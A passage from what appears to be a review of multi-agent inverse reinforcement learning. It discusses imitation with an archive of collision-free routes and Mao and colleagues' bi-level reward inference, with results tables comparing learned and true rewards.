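The program starts with recordings of these experts and trains imitators on them with MA-AIRL, the adversarial method of Yu and colleagues. It scores every route the imitators try on reaching the goal quickly and avoiding collisions, and saves the best ones in an archive. Once the archive holds a route with a high enough combined score for every agent, it replaces the original recordings as the expert demonstrations.

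The table gives averages over 30 training runs, using a true reward that includes a penalty of 100 for each collision.

| Agents | Collisions | Average return per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts trained alone | 3.0 | −220 |
| MA-GAIL | 2.0 | −119 |
| MA-AIRL | 1.3 | −43 |
| MA-AIRL with the archive | 0.7 | 12 |

The archive roughly halved collisions compared with plain MA-AIRL. But plain MA-AIRL already had fewer than half as many collisions as the experts it imitated, so most of the improvement over the experts did not depend on the archive.

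As in the orchard experiment, the designer defined what counts as cooperation. The experts had never met another agent, so their recordings could not show how to avoid colliding with one. A designer who can score routes for avoiding collisions could use the same score as a reward and train both agents together. Ueki and Takadama compared their method only with the experts and other imitation methods, so the experiment does not show whether the demonstrations and the archive improve on that simpler approach.

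Villin and Dimitrakakis set the artificial partner's altruism level by hand in their kitchen simulation, but they did not need a score for cooperation. They inferred what would help a chef from how the hostile chefs behaved.

### True rewards as a benchmark

Several recent studies compare agents trained on inferred rewards with agents that have the true rewards. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the learner knows its own reward but has to infer the other agent's while interacting with it. The program repeatedly adjusts the inferred reward to explain the other agent's behaviour in the latest encounters, then changes the learner's behaviour to increase the learner's own reward. The other agent's response provides new evidence for the next adjustment.

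In four simulated tasks, agents trained on the learned rewards scored within about 5 per cent of agents given the true rewards. Mao and colleagues treat the score with true rewards as the best achievable result and aim only to match it. Like other simulations with known rewards, the experiment therefore tests how well a method recovers the reward, but doesn't test whether it can improve on a designer's reward.

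One of their results also shows that the true individual rewards need not lead to the best outcome for everyone. In a game of deception, two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target. One tries to get close to it while both keep an adversary away. An older method that wrongly assumes that both sides have the same reward produced higher scores for both:

| Rewards used in training | Cooperating agents' score | Adversary's score |
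|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 5.0 | −18.9 |
| Rewards learned by Mao and colleagues' method | 4.8 | −19.5 |
| Rewards learned by assuming that both sides share one | 7.6 | −13.1 |

Mao and colleagues count the last result as a failure because it does not match what agents with the true rewards would do. A designer who wanted both sides to do well would prefer it. However, the adversary also followed a policy computed from the learned rewards, and a real adversary might not. The same assumption worked poorly when a robot and a simulated person had to navigate around each other. The robot scored −54.2 and the simulated person −38.1, compared with −21.1 and −13.2 using Mao and colleagues' method.
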